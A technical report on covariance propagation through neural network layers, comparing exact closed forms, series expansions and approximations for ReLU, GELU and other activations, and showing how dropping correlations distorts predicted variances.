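# Propagating covariance through neural network layers, and the cost of ignoring correlations between units

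## What is being computed and how to judge it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Covariance propagation is a way to work out how far the output would have moved if the input had been slightly different, or if training had settled on slightly different weights, which can't be seen from the output alone. The calculation carries a mean and a covariance matrix from layer to layer instead of single values, and produces a prediction with an uncertainty attached. It takes one pass, whereas the obvious alternative is to run the network thousands of times with random perturbations and measure the spread of the outputs.

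Most of the computation goes into the covariances, which measure how pairs of numbers inside the network vary together. Many methods drop them and keep only the variances. How much harm this does depends on the network and on what counts as a good uncertainty estimate.

### Layers, moments and a two-unit example

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, write a standard layer as two steps. First, an affine map multiplies the input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving y = Wx + b. Then a nonlinear function g acts on each entry of y separately, giving z = g(y). A common choice of g is the ReLU, max(0, y), which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry corresponds to a unit, whose value in y is called its pre-activation and whose value in z is called its activation. The vector z then becomes the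 next layer's input x.

Now let x be random. Each unit has a mean (its average value) and a variance (its average squared deviation from that mean). Each pair of units also has a covariance, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two units tend to be high together. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

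Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two units be y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁. The units have variances 2 and 1. Because both contain x₁, their covariance is 1 and their correlation is about 0.71. If we ignore the nonlinear function and the next layer adds the units, the result is 2x₁ + x₂, with variance 5. If the next layer subtracts them instead, only x₂ is left, with variance 1. Using only the two variances gives 2 + 1 = 3 in both cases, which is too small for the sum and too large for the difference. The correct calculation also adds twice the covariance for the sum and subtracts it for the difference.

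### Uncertain inputs and uncertain weights

Randomness can enter at two places, the first of which is the input. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, study a small network that estimates the health of lithium-ion battery cells from two numbers derived from electrical measurements. Temperature fluctuations make those numbers uncertain, and the question is how much of that uncertainty reaches the estimate. The weights stay fixed. This analysis suits a tester who has a finished model and no access to its training, and it also shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs. To these uses, Wright and colleagues add studying robustness to noise and to adversarial attacks (small input changes chosen to fool the model).

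The other source of uncertainty is the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the weight posterior, which describes the values that remain plausible after training. In practice, this posterior is usually approximated by a Gaussian. If the approximation is good, propagating it to the output gives a wider spread where the data left the weights poorly determined. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the result to decide when an image classifier should decline to answer. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) also uses propagation during training, where the objective contains an average over all plausible weights. Computing that average by formula removes the sampling noise from the training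 signal.

A third source of uncertainty is noise in the observations, which scatter even when the input and weights are known exactly. In a regression with constant noise, the variance to compare with data is the propagated variance plus the noise variance. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, call this scatter aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty due to limited knowledge of the model epistemic. Wright and colleagues, though, use "aleatoric" for output uncertainty that comes from uncertain inputs, so the labels don't reliably show what a given method propagates.

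### The Monte Carlo baseline

Monte Carlo estimation runs the network on N random inputs (or with N random sets of weights) and takes the mean and covariance of the outputs. It needs no theory of the layers, and with enough runs it can reach any desired accuracy for any architecture. It is therefore both an alternative to propagation and the reference for checking it.

The sampling error shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√N for N runs, so each extra decimal digit requires a hundred times as many runs. Thompson and McCrory measured this on their battery network, where they could compare the estimates with exact formulas. Going from a thousand runs to a million cut the typical error in the output mean from 0.0022 to 0.000068, a factor of 32, which is almost exactly the predicted √1000. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues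 (2026) give the same rate for networks whose outputs have variance of order one, where a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs.

A variance estimated from many runs can still have a noticeable error. For a roughly Gaussian output, the relative error is about √(2/N), which is 14% for a hundred runs and 0.5% for the 75,000 that Wright and colleagues used as their reference. A propagation method that differs from such a reference by 0.3% on a single input may therefore be correct. The probabilities of rare events are much harder to estimate. In an insurance model, Thompson and colleagues found that a thousand samples underestimated the probability of a very large claim from a high-risk driver by a factor of about 10⁸, and that it took 10¹¹ samples to agree with their exact calculation.

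One run through a layer with d units in and d units out takes about d² multiplications, so N runs take Nd². Carrying the full covariance matrix through the same layer takes on the order of d³, as Wu, Nowozin and colleagues point out. At width 1,000, full-covariance propagation therefore takes roughly as many operations as a thousand Monte Carlo runs. A thousand runs give variances to within about 4 or 5%, which is a fairly demanding standard for full-covariance propagation to match. Diagonal propagation takes far less computation, only a small multiple of a single run.

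### The layer-by-layer loop

For fixed weights and an uncertain input, full-covariance propagation is a short loop:

1. Start with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the input.
2. Pass them through the affine map: μ → Wμ + b and Σ → WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat the pre-activations as Gaussian with these moments, and compute the mean and covariance of the activations.
4. Take these as the new μ and Σ and go back to step 2 for the next layer. Stop after the last layer.

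Step 2 is exact for any distribution of x. The deviation of y from its mean is W(x − μ), and averaging the products of all pairs of entries in this vector gives WΣWᵀ. In the two-unit example, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) and Σ is the identity matrix, so WΣWᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which gives the same variances and covariance as before. The same rule applies to convolutions because they are also linear. If the weights are uncertain, the covariance has additional terms.

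Step 3 introduces the approximation. The mean of max(0, y) depends on the whole distribution of y, but the loop has kept only the mean and covariance. If we assume y is Gaussian, these are enough, because they determine a Gaussian completely. For common activation functions, the required averages then have known formulas or good approximations. Replacing each layer's true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance is called moment matching.

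Pre-activations are approximated as Gaussian because each is a weighted sum of many activations, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many weakly dependent terms tends towards a Gaussian even if the terms are not Gaussian themselves. ReLU activations are not Gaussian, since a ReLU unit whose pre-activation is Gaussian with mean zero outputs exactly 0 half the time. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues tested the approximation on a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and the Gaussian outputs agreed closely with 20,000 Monte Carlo samples both before and after training.

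Propagating covariance is still an approximation because it treats the pre-activations of every layer as Gaussian. If the input is Gaussian and the weights are fixed, this is exactly true in the first hidden layer, so a network with one hidden layer gets its output mean and variance exactly when the activation formulas are exact. From the second hidden layer on, the pre-activations are no longer guaranteed to be Gaussian. Wolinski and Arbel (2022) note in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* that the assumption can be justified as the number of units per layer tends to infinity, but that both theory and experiments challenge it at finite width. The justification is also in some tension with the method, because the central limit theorem relies on weak dependence between units, while strong dependence is the reason for carrying covariances.

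The idea of propagating Gaussian moments through nonlinear units goes back to Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*. They wanted to infer the hidden causes of images in networks with random units, which required the mean and variance of a unit's output when its input is Gaussian. They gave formulas for linear, binary and rectified (ReLU) units, and an upper bound on the variance for sigmoidal units. Because Frey and Hinton treated the hidden units as independent Gaussians, their method tracks means and variances but no covariances, which this report calls diagonal propagation.

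### Measures of agreement

Two measures compare propagated moments with the Monte Carlo reference. The simpler one is the variance ratio, which is the propagated variance divided by the Monte Carlo variance. A value below 1 means overconfidence. The ratio covers one output at a time and ignores errors in the mean. Wright and colleagues report the inverse, so their 1.01 corresponds to about 0.99 here.

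The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the mean and the whole covariance matrix at once. For a reference Gaussian p and a propagated Gaussian q with k outputs it is

KL(p‖q) = ½ [ tr(Σ_q⁻¹Σ_p) + (μ_q − μ_p)ᵀ Σ_q⁻¹ (μ_q − μ_p) − k + ln(det Σ_q / det Σ_p) ].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q are identical. With one output and equal means, it reduces to ½(1/r − 1 + ln r), where r is the variance of q divided by that of p. A ratio of 0.1 gives 3.35 and a ratio of 10 gives 0.70, so this direction penalizes overconfidence in q much more than excess caution. Swapping p and q reverses that, so interpreting a paper's numbers requires knowing which direction it uses. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) uses the Gaussian with the Monte Carlo mean and covariance as its reference, which separates errors in the moments from the fact that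 the true output is not Gaussian. Measuring errors of shape as well requires a distance between whole distributions, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

The remaining measures need observed outcomes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the log of the probability, or probability density, that the model assigned to the observed outcome. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Lower is better, though some papers report the log-likelihood itself, where higher is better. A model can improve its NLL by predicting means closer to the data or more accurate variances. If the data come from p, predicting q instead of p raises the expected NLL by exactly KL(p‖q).

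Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. For a Gaussian prediction, the 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ, and about 95% of test outcomes should fall inside it. If the mean is right but the stated variance is half the correct value, coverage drops to 83%, and at a quarter it drops to 67%. Coverage doesn't measure whether the intervals are wider for inputs with more uncertain outcomes, since a model can reach 95% overall with the same interval for every input. Interval coverage also differs from the "coverage at risk" that Wieczorek and colleagues report, which is the largest share of inputs a classifier can answer while keeping its error rate under a set limit.

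For classifiers, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average of the gaps between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If a bin holds 100 images with an average confidence of 90%, and the classifier gets 80 right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The result depends somewhat on the binning. Thompson and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

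### Faithful is not the same as calibrated

The measures assess either faithfulness or calibration, and papers often mix the two. A calculation is faithful if its propagated moments match the Monte Carlo reference for the given network and assumed randomness, which can be checked without labels. It is calibrated if its stated uncertainties match the errors the model makes on real data. A perfectly faithful calculation can still be badly calibrated if the weight posterior or noise model is wrong, or if the test data differ from the training data.

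The reverse can also happen, as Kuang and Lin show with a toy example. The model outputs aZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian and a is the only adjustable parameter. The true variance of the output is a², but an error in the propagation code makes it compute 2a instead. Training the model through this code on data with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a = ½, because the computed variance is then 1. Coverage is 95% and NLL is as low as it can be. But the true variance of the model's output is ¼, so the variance ratio is 4 and the method fails the faithfulness test badly.

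If someone then fixes the bug without retraining the model, the stated variance becomes ¼, which is the correct value for this model. But the 95% intervals shrink to half their width and contain only 67% of the data. The predictions are now overconfident because training had adapted the parameter to the error.

A similar gap appears in real networks. Thompson and colleagues trained classifier heads (final layers on top of a fixed image network) with several methods. Their own method computes the output distribution of one Bayesian ReLU layer exactly, while the moment-matching method of Wu, Nowozin and colleagues approximates it. The exact method had a worse ECE on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 (2.45% against 1.45%) but a better one on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (3.14% against 7.94%). Each head was trained separately, so these numbers compare whole pipelines and don't isolate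 the accuracy of the propagation.

Some methods aim at calibration directly. Wieczorek and colleagues use diagonal propagation and multiply the variances at certain layers by scale factors chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. Averaged over six benchmarks, ECE is 2.19% with this step and 4.06% without any such correction. This helps users of the classifier, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness because the scale factors can compensate for dropped correlations, a poor weight posterior or both.

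Kuang and Lin train a Bayesian network with Monte Carlo sampling, freeze it, and then apply each propagation method to the same weights, scoring each by its KL divergence from the Monte Carlo result. This isolates propagation because training can't compensate for a method's errors. A tester who wants to know how input noise affects a finished model needs this kind of evidence. Someone deploying predictions needs calibration on data like their own, and may reasonably accept a method that provides it even if it propagates uncertainty inaccurately.

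## Computing the covariance after an activation function

Step 3 of the loop turns the mean and covariance of the pre-activations into the mean and covariance of the activations. Each mean and variance involves a single unit and has a short formula, but each covariance between two units is much harder to compute. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 of these covariances.

### One ReLU unit

Let y be a Gaussian pre-activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let z = max(0, y). Write m = μ/σ for the mean in units of standard deviations, φ for the standard Gaussian density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function, so that Φ(m) is the probability that y is positive. Then

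E[z] = μΦ(m) + σφ(m)

Var(z) = (μ² + σ²)Φ(m) + μσφ(m) − E[z]².

If the mean input to a ReLU is 3 standard deviations above zero, the unit is almost always on, and the mean and variance pass through nearly unchanged. If the mean is 3 standard deviations below zero, the output is almost always zero and its variance is about 0.0002σ², where σ² is the input variance. If the mean is zero, the output has 34% of the input variance. Diagonal propagation needs only the formulas for the output mean and variance.

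### Two ReLU units

The covariance of two activations is E[z₁z₂] − E[z₁]E[z₂]. The means are known, but the expected product is an integral over both pre-activations at once:

E[z₁z₂] = ∫₀^∞ ∫₀^∞ y₁y₂ p(y₁, y₂) dy₁ dy₂,

where p is their joint Gaussian density. If the units were independent, p would split into two factors and the integral into the product of the two means. With correlated units p doesn't split, and in general no elementary function gives the answer. The result depends on five numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. For ReLU, rescaling each unit by its standard deviation leaves three, which are m₁, m₂ and the correlation ρ. Numerical integration would work for a single pair, but not for half a million pairs in every layer.

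If both means are zero, the integral does have an elementary solution. Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, give it as

E[z₁z₂] = σ₁σ₂ { [ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²)] / 2π + ρ/4 }.

If two pre-activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, each ReLU activation has mean φ(0) = 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. The expected product of the activations is 0.304, and subtracting the product of their means, 0.159, leaves a covariance of 0.145. The correlation therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.145/0.341 = 0.43.

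Negative correlations shrink more than positive ones. With ρ = −0.5, the covariance after the ReLU is −0.105 and the correlation is −0.31. Even at ρ = −1, the correlation after the ReLU is only −0.47, because the two units are never both active, so the product z₁z₂ is always zero.

Hidden units rarely have means of exactly zero, so a usable method has to handle any m₁ and m₂.

### An asymptote plus a Gaussian-shaped correction

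Wu and colleagues, in their 2018 method for training Bayesian networks, start from the case where the integral becomes easy. If m₁ is very large, the first unit is always on, so z₁ = y₁ and only one ReLU remains. The covariance is then ρσ₁σ₂Φ(m₂), the covariance before the ReLU times the probability that the second unit is on. Making this expression symmetric in the two units gives, with both standard deviations set to 1,

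A = E[z₁]E[z₂] + ρΦ(m₁)Φ(m₂).

This is the asymptote, which approaches the true E[z₁z₂] when either mean is far from zero. The true value exceeds it by a small bump centred on m₁ = m₂ = 0, which Wu and colleagues model as exp(−Q), where Q is a quadratic in m₁ and m₂. They choose the coefficients of Q so that the bump has the right height and curvature at the origin. In the example, the asymptote gives 0.159 + 0.125 = 0.284 and the true value is 0.304, so the bump should be 0.020 high.

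The formula uses only Φ, the exponential, the logarithm and the arcsine, so any deep learning framework can evaluate and differentiate it, which matters when propagation is part of training. But each activation function needs its own derivation, and Wu and colleagues provide one for only the ReLU and the Heaviside step (1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise).

The paper's printed coefficients for ReLU appear to contain two errors. The table defines g = arcsin ρ + ρ/(1 + √(1 − ρ²)) and sets the height of the bump to g/2π. At ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.126, about six times too large. Changing the plus sign before the fraction to a minus and the height to ρg/2π gives the correct value, 0.020, and the other printed coefficients then give the correct curvature too. The missing factor ρ seems to have been printed in the row for the Heaviside function instead, where the paper's appendix doesn't include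 it.

### A power series in the correlation

Wright and colleagues found a solution that isn't tied to one activation function. Their theorem covers any function g that acts on each unit separately, provided that the mean of its output is well defined and has derivatives. For Gaussian pre-activations with correlation ρ,

Cov(z₁, z₂) = Σₖ (ρᵏ/k!) · (σ₁ᵏ ∂ᵏE[z₁]/∂μ₁ᵏ) · (σ₂ᵏ ∂ᵏE[z₂]/∂μ₂ᵏ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

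Each term is a product of one factor per unit, so no double integral remains. We then only need to differentiate the formula for the mean of a single unit.

The theorem follows from a Taylor expansion in the covariance c = ρσ₁σ₂. With the means and variances fixed, E[g(y₁)g(y₂)] is a function of c. By Price's theorem, a result about Gaussian variables that Alfadly and colleagues also build on, its derivative with respect to c is E[g′(y₁)g′(y₂)], and its k-th derivative is E[g⁽ᵏ⁾(y₁)g⁽ᵏ⁾(y₂)]. At c = 0 the units are independent, so this expectation is the product of E[g⁽ᵏ⁾(y₁)] and E[g⁽ᵏ⁾(y₂)]. Each factor is the k-th derivative of that unit's mean output with respect to μ, because changing μ shifts y. The Taylor series around c = 0 therefore has the coefficients in the theorem, and subtracting its constant term, E[z₁]E[z₂], gives the covariance.

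Wright and colleagues instead prove the theorem with Fourier transforms, which avoids differentiating g. This is convenient for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Averaging over a Gaussian smooths the corner, so the mean output has derivatives of every order.

For ReLU the series begins

σ₁σ₂ [ ρΦ(m₁)Φ(m₂) + (ρ²/2)φ(m₁)φ(m₂) + (ρ³/6)m₁m₂φ(m₁)φ(m₂) + (ρ⁴/24)(m₁² − 1)(m₂² − 1)φ(m₁)φ(m₂) + … ].

The leading term is the covariance before the ReLU multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. The asymptote of Wu and colleagues contributes exactly this term to the covariance, so their Gaussian bump approximates the sum of the later terms.

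With means of 0 and variances of 1, partial sums of the series give these covariances:

| Terms kept | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1250 | 0.2250 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.1449 | 0.2895 | 0.3296 |
| 4 | 0.1453 | 0.2938 | 0.3362 |
| all | 0.1453 | 0.2956 | 0.3408 |

The sum of two terms of the series is within 0.3% of the exact value at ρ = 0.5, but at ρ = 1 the sum of four terms is still 1.4% too low. High correlations are common when few inputs are uncertain. With a single random input, every pair of units in the first hidden layer has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, where the series converges most slowly.

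Truncating the series always gives a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of the units has a negative variance. Taken over all pairs, the k-th term is the elementwise k-th power of the correlation matrix with its rows and columns rescaled, which is valid by the Schur product theorem. Putting the exact variances on the diagonal keeps the matrix valid because the truncated series can only underestimate them. The Gaussian bump approximates each pair separately, so it doesn't guarantee a valid matrix.

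Kuang and Lin object that someone has to derive each coefficient of the series by hand. That is fair for an unfamiliar activation function. For ReLU, Heaviside and GELU, though, Wright and colleagues give a general formula for the k-th derivative in terms of Hermite polynomials, which a two-line recursion generates. GELU is the function yΦ(y), a smooth relative of ReLU, and its mean output is

E[z] = μΦ(a) + (σ²/√(1 + σ²)) φ(a), with a = μ/√(1 + σ²).

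Its first derivative is Φ(a) + μφ(a)/(1 + σ²)^(3/2). The paper's main text omits the factor μ in the second term, but the appendix gives the correct formula.

### Measured errors of the two approximations

Wright and colleagues compared both methods with numerical integration for a pair of ReLU units with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, letting each mean range from −5 to 5. They report these maximum absolute errors:

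| Method | Maximum error |
|---|---|
| Approximation of Wu and colleagues | 0.116 |
| Series, first order | 0.020 |
| Series, fourth order | 0.0004 |

The reported error of 0.116, which is large relative to the example's covariance of 0.145, probably reflects the misprint rather than the method. With means of zero, replacing √(1 − ρ²) by ρ in the printed formula's definition of g gives an error of 0.1160, which matches the reported figure to every digit given. The slip is easy to make because the paper writes the square root as a ρ with a bar over it. It is also hard to see how a correction could add so much error, since the asymptote without it equals the first-order series and is never off by more than 0.020.

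With the coefficients corrected, the maximum error at ρ = 0.5 is about 0.0001, so the approximation is about as accurate as four terms of the series. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' outputs, which agreed closely with Monte Carlo, and with Wright and colleagues' finding that small Bayesian networks trained with each method had nearly the same test likelihoods.

The first-order series has its largest error, 0.020, when both means are zero, as in the two-unit example (0.1453 − 0.1250). The terms omitted at fourth order total at most about 0.00012 at this correlation, so most of the reported 0.0004 error probably comes from the numerical integration used as the reference.

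These errors are for a single value of the correlation, and both methods become less accurate as correlations grow. With ρ = 0.9 and means of 1 and −1, the true covariance is 0.136. The error is 0.001 with four terms of the series and 0.004 with the repaired approximation.

### Exact closed forms

Kuang and Lin remove the truncation by giving exact covariances for the ReLU, GELU, Heaviside, sine and probit activation functions, where probit is the S-shaped function 2Φ(y) − 1.

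The idea is clearest for the probit activation Φ(y), which is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian Z falls below y. The average of Φ(y₁)Φ(y₂) is therefore the probability that Z₁ − y₁ and Z₂ − y₂ are both negative. These differences are jointly Gaussian, with variances 1 + σ₁² and 1 + σ₂², so this average is a value of the bivariate normal distribution function Φ₂. Φ₂(h, k; ρ) is the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ fall below h and k, respectively.

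GELU has an extra factor y, which Kuang and Lin remove with Stein's identity. For jointly Gaussian y₁ and y₂, the simplest form of the identity is E[(y₁ − μ₁)f(y₂)] = Cov(y₁, y₂) E[f′(y₂)]. Applying it repeatedly replaces each factor y with a derivative until only Φ₂ and Gaussian densities remain. The ReLU result then follows as a limit, because GELU(λy)/λ approaches max(0, y) as λ grows, and the Heaviside result follows from probit in the same way. For sine, the characteristic function of the Gaussian gives the required expectations directly.

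For ReLU the result is

Cov(z₁, z₂) = (μ₁μ₂ + c)Φ₂ + σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)φ₂ + μ₂σ₁φ(m₁)Φ((m₂ − ρm₁)/√(1 − ρ²)) + μ₁σ₂φ(m₂)Φ((m₁ − ρm₂)/√(1 − ρ²)) − E[z₁]E[z₂],

where c is the covariance of the pre-activations and φ₂ is the density that belongs to Φ₂, both taken at (m₁, m₂; ρ). In the two-unit example, μ₁ and μ₂ are zero and only three terms survive. Φ₂ is 1/3 and φ₂ is 0.184, so the covariance is 0.167 + 0.138 − 0.159 = 0.145, as before. The GELU formula has the same ingredients and gives 0.148 for the same pre-activations, with variances of 0.346.

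Three of the other functions have formulas short enough to list. In these formulas, a = μ/√(1 + σ²) as for GELU, r = c/√((1 + σ₁²)(1 + σ₂²)) and s = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2.

| Function | Mean | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviside | Φ(m) | Φ₂(m₁, m₂; ρ) − Φ(m₁)Φ(m₂) |
| Probit | 2Φ(a) − 1 | 4[Φ₂(a₁, a₂; r) − Φ(a₁)Φ(a₂)] |
| Sine | e^(−σ²/2) sin μ | ½e^(−s)[(eᶜ − 1)cos(μ₁ − μ₂) − (e⁻ᶜ − 1)cos(μ₁ + μ₂)] |

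"Closed form" is slightly generous, because Φ₂ is a double integral with a name. Many software packages evaluate it by quasi-Monte Carlo, which is far too slow here. Kuang and Lin instead use an identity that reduces it to one dimension:

Φ₂(h, k; ρ) − Φ(h)Φ(k) = (1/2π) ∫₀^(arcsin ρ) exp[ −(h² + k² − 2hk sin θ) / (2cos²θ) ] dθ.

They evaluate the integral at ten points for every pair. Computing the difference directly also avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which would lose precision. At h = k = 0 the integrand is 1 everywhere, and ρ = 0.5 gives 1/12. Adding ¼ gives the 1/3 used above.

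The formulas are fast enough to use. In a GELU network with residual connections and five hidden layers of 400 units, one pass took 88 milliseconds, while 65,536 quasi-Monte Carlo samples took 1.79 seconds. With twenty layers of 100 units, the times were 24 and 878 milliseconds. This comparison favors propagation somewhat, since few users need that many samples. At the same speed per sample, Monte Carlo could do about 3,200 runs of the wide network in 88 milliseconds, and ordinary random sampling would then give variances to within about 2.5%. In wide layers, the affine step limits the speed of propagation, because the computation time for its matrix products grows with the cube of the width, while that of the activation step grows with the square for both the series and the closed forms.

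Kuang and Lin also compared their exact formulas with the series of Wright and colleagues, cut off after one to five terms, using frozen Bayesian networks with one hidden layer of GELU units on regression data. Adding terms brought the predictions closer to Monte Carlo, but the exact formulas came closest, improving the KL divergence by about a factor of ten. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the relative error in the variance, so a tenfold reduction in KL corresponds to only about a threefold reduction in the variance error.

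Both papers overstate their priority on ReLU. Wright and colleagues write that the literature contains no exact solution for the covariance, and Kuang and Lin write that nobody knew a closed form before theirs. But in 2020 Alfadly and colleagues had already published an exact expression for ReLU that holds for any means. The expression is an awkward infinite series of Hermite polynomials and incomplete gamma functions, with one form for correlations below 1/√2 in magnitude and another for those above. Kuang and Lin themselves also point to a derivation by the statistician Bengt Muthén in *Moments of the censored and truncated bivariate normal distribution* (1990). Statisticians call a Gaussian passed through a ReLU a censored Gaussian, so the formula is older than its use in neural networks. The new results in the 2026 paper are those for GELU and residual layers.

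### Residual layers

A residual layer adds its input to its output through a skip path: z = g(Ax + b) + Cx + d. Many modern networks consist mostly of such layers, usually with C equal to the identity matrix. The activation and the skip path are correlated because both are functions of the same x. The covariance of outputs i and j is therefore the sum of the covariance of their activations, the covariance of their skip values, and two cross terms, each the covariance between one output's activation and the other's skip value.

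The cross terms are easy to compute because only one of the two variables has passed through the nonlinear function. By Stein's identity, the covariance between g(yᵢ) and a skip value is the covariance between yᵢ and that value, multiplied by the average slope of g. For ReLU, the average slope is Φ(mᵢ), the probability that the unit is on.

Suppose the two pre-activations in the example also travel along the skip path, so that each output is max(0, y) + y. The covariance between an activation and its own skip value is ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the variance of each output is 0.341 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341. Leaving out the cross terms gives 1.341, which is 43% too low. The covariance of the two outputs is 0.145 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.145, compared with 0.645 without the cross terms. An implementation that adds the two paths as if they were independent makes these errors even if its activation formulas are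 exact.

For a skip path that spans several layers, Kuang and Lin append the saved input to the vector of activations and carry both forward. The covariance matrix then includes the cross terms automatically, but it is larger.

### Tests on whole networks

The errors so far concern single pairs of units. To test full-covariance propagation on a complete network, Wright and colleagues computed output variances with their series and with an earlier method by Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, from *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input* (2018). As Alfadly and colleagues describe it, the earlier method picks one ReLU layer and replaces everything before and after it with linear maps, instead of going layer by layer. This leaves an affine map, a ReLU and another affine map. The method then uses exact formulas for this small network, except that the 2018 variance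 formula is exact only if the pre-activations have mean zero.

The random networks had four or eight layers. The fully connected ones took 100 uncertain inputs and had 100 units per hidden layer, and the convolutional ones took 20 × 20 inputs and had ten channels. A further convolutional network was trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and received test images with Gaussian noise added. Each test had 200 repetitions. Inverting the paper's average ratios gives these approximate variance ratios:

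| Network | Wright and colleagues | Bibi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| MNIST, ten outputs | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.72 |

The earlier method, by Bibi and colleagues, varies from case to case in a way the averages don't show. On the random networks, the standard deviation of the paper's ratio across repetitions was between 0.24 and 0.42 for their method and at most 0.017 for the series. A user with one network and one input therefore can't correct the earlier method with a constant factor.

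These results are good evidence that layer-by-layer propagation with full covariances is accurate for ReLU networks of this size. They are weaker evidence about the covariance formula itself, because one method keeps every ReLU while the other keeps a single layer of them, and the two also use different variance formulas. Wright and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the network, which their method preserves. They didn't test the 2020 formula of Alfadly and colleagues, which drops the zero-mean assumption and which its inventors found to be much tighter.

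### Functions without exact formulas

Even the mean of the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), has no closed form. The usual approximation, from Daunizeau (2017), evaluates the sigmoid at μ/√(1 + 0.368σ²). Wright and colleagues differentiate this approximation and insert the derivatives in their series to get covariances. They note that the best constant depends on the range of means and variances, and that π/8 ≈ 0.393 sometimes fits better than 0.368. Alternatively, one can replace the sigmoid with a rescaled Φ and use the exact probit formulas. Both methods also work for tanh, which is a stretched and shifted sigmoid. With either method, computing the covariance with more terms or digits doesn't remove the error from approximating the function.

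Max pooling keeps the largest of several values, so it doesn't act on each unit separately and none of the three solutions applies directly. But the maximum of two values can be written as max(u, v) = u + max(0, v − u), which is a ReLU with a skip path, so the residual formulas cover it. Larger pools need several such steps, each with its own Gaussian approximation. Wright and colleagues avoided the problem in their MNIST test by using strided convolutions instead of pooling.

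Softmax is the most important gap, and Kuang and Lin describe computing its exact moments as an open problem. It exponentiates each score in a vector and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs are positive, sum to 1, and each depend on every input.

This is often tolerable in a classifier, because softmax comes last and propagation can stop at the scores. If the scores are Gaussian, the probability that class i outscores class j is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/s), where s² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2cᵢⱼ is the variance of their difference and cᵢⱼ is their covariance. For training, Wu and colleagues approximate the average log-probability of the correct class by a second-order expansion around the mean scores. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, propagation can't stop before softmax, because attention layers apply it in the middle of the network, to scores that are themselves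 products of uncertain quantities, and later layers depend on the result.

### Which solution to use

The exact formulas should be the default for ReLU, GELU, probit, Heaviside and sine. They hold at every correlation, apply to residual layers, and add little computation per pair compared with the matrix products. They require a fast routine for Φ₂, which the ten-point integral provides.

The series is the better choice for any other function that acts on each unit separately and has a known or well-approximated mean, or when simple code matters more than the last percent of accuracy. Two terms are enough for ReLU if correlations stay below about 0.5, and four are a reasonable default otherwise. The variances should come from their exact formula where one exists. If the fourth term still changes the output variance noticeably, the correlations are too strong for a short series.

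There is little reason to use Wu and colleagues' approximation in new code, but no urgent reason to replace it in a ReLU or Heaviside network that already uses it, once the coefficients have been checked. For two ReLU units with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the code should return a covariance of 0.145, but it will return 0.251 if it follows the printed table.

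## What ignoring correlations does to the predicted variance

Diagonal propagation skips the covariance formulas. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the lack of exact formulas in earlier work, but the usual reason today is to save compute. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), for example, derives the covariance between two units and then drops it "for faster compute". The variances of a layer's units can still be exact, but an error appears when the next layer adds the units together.

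### The deleted terms

A pre-activation in the next layer is a weighted sum y = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b. Its deviation from its mean is the sum of the deviations wᵢ(zᵢ − E[zᵢ]). Squaring that sum and averaging gives

Var(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ² Var(zᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ).

When computing the variance of a weighted sum of n units, diagonal propagation keeps the n variance terms and drops the n(n − 1) covariance terms. At width 100, it drops 9,900 of the 10,000 terms.

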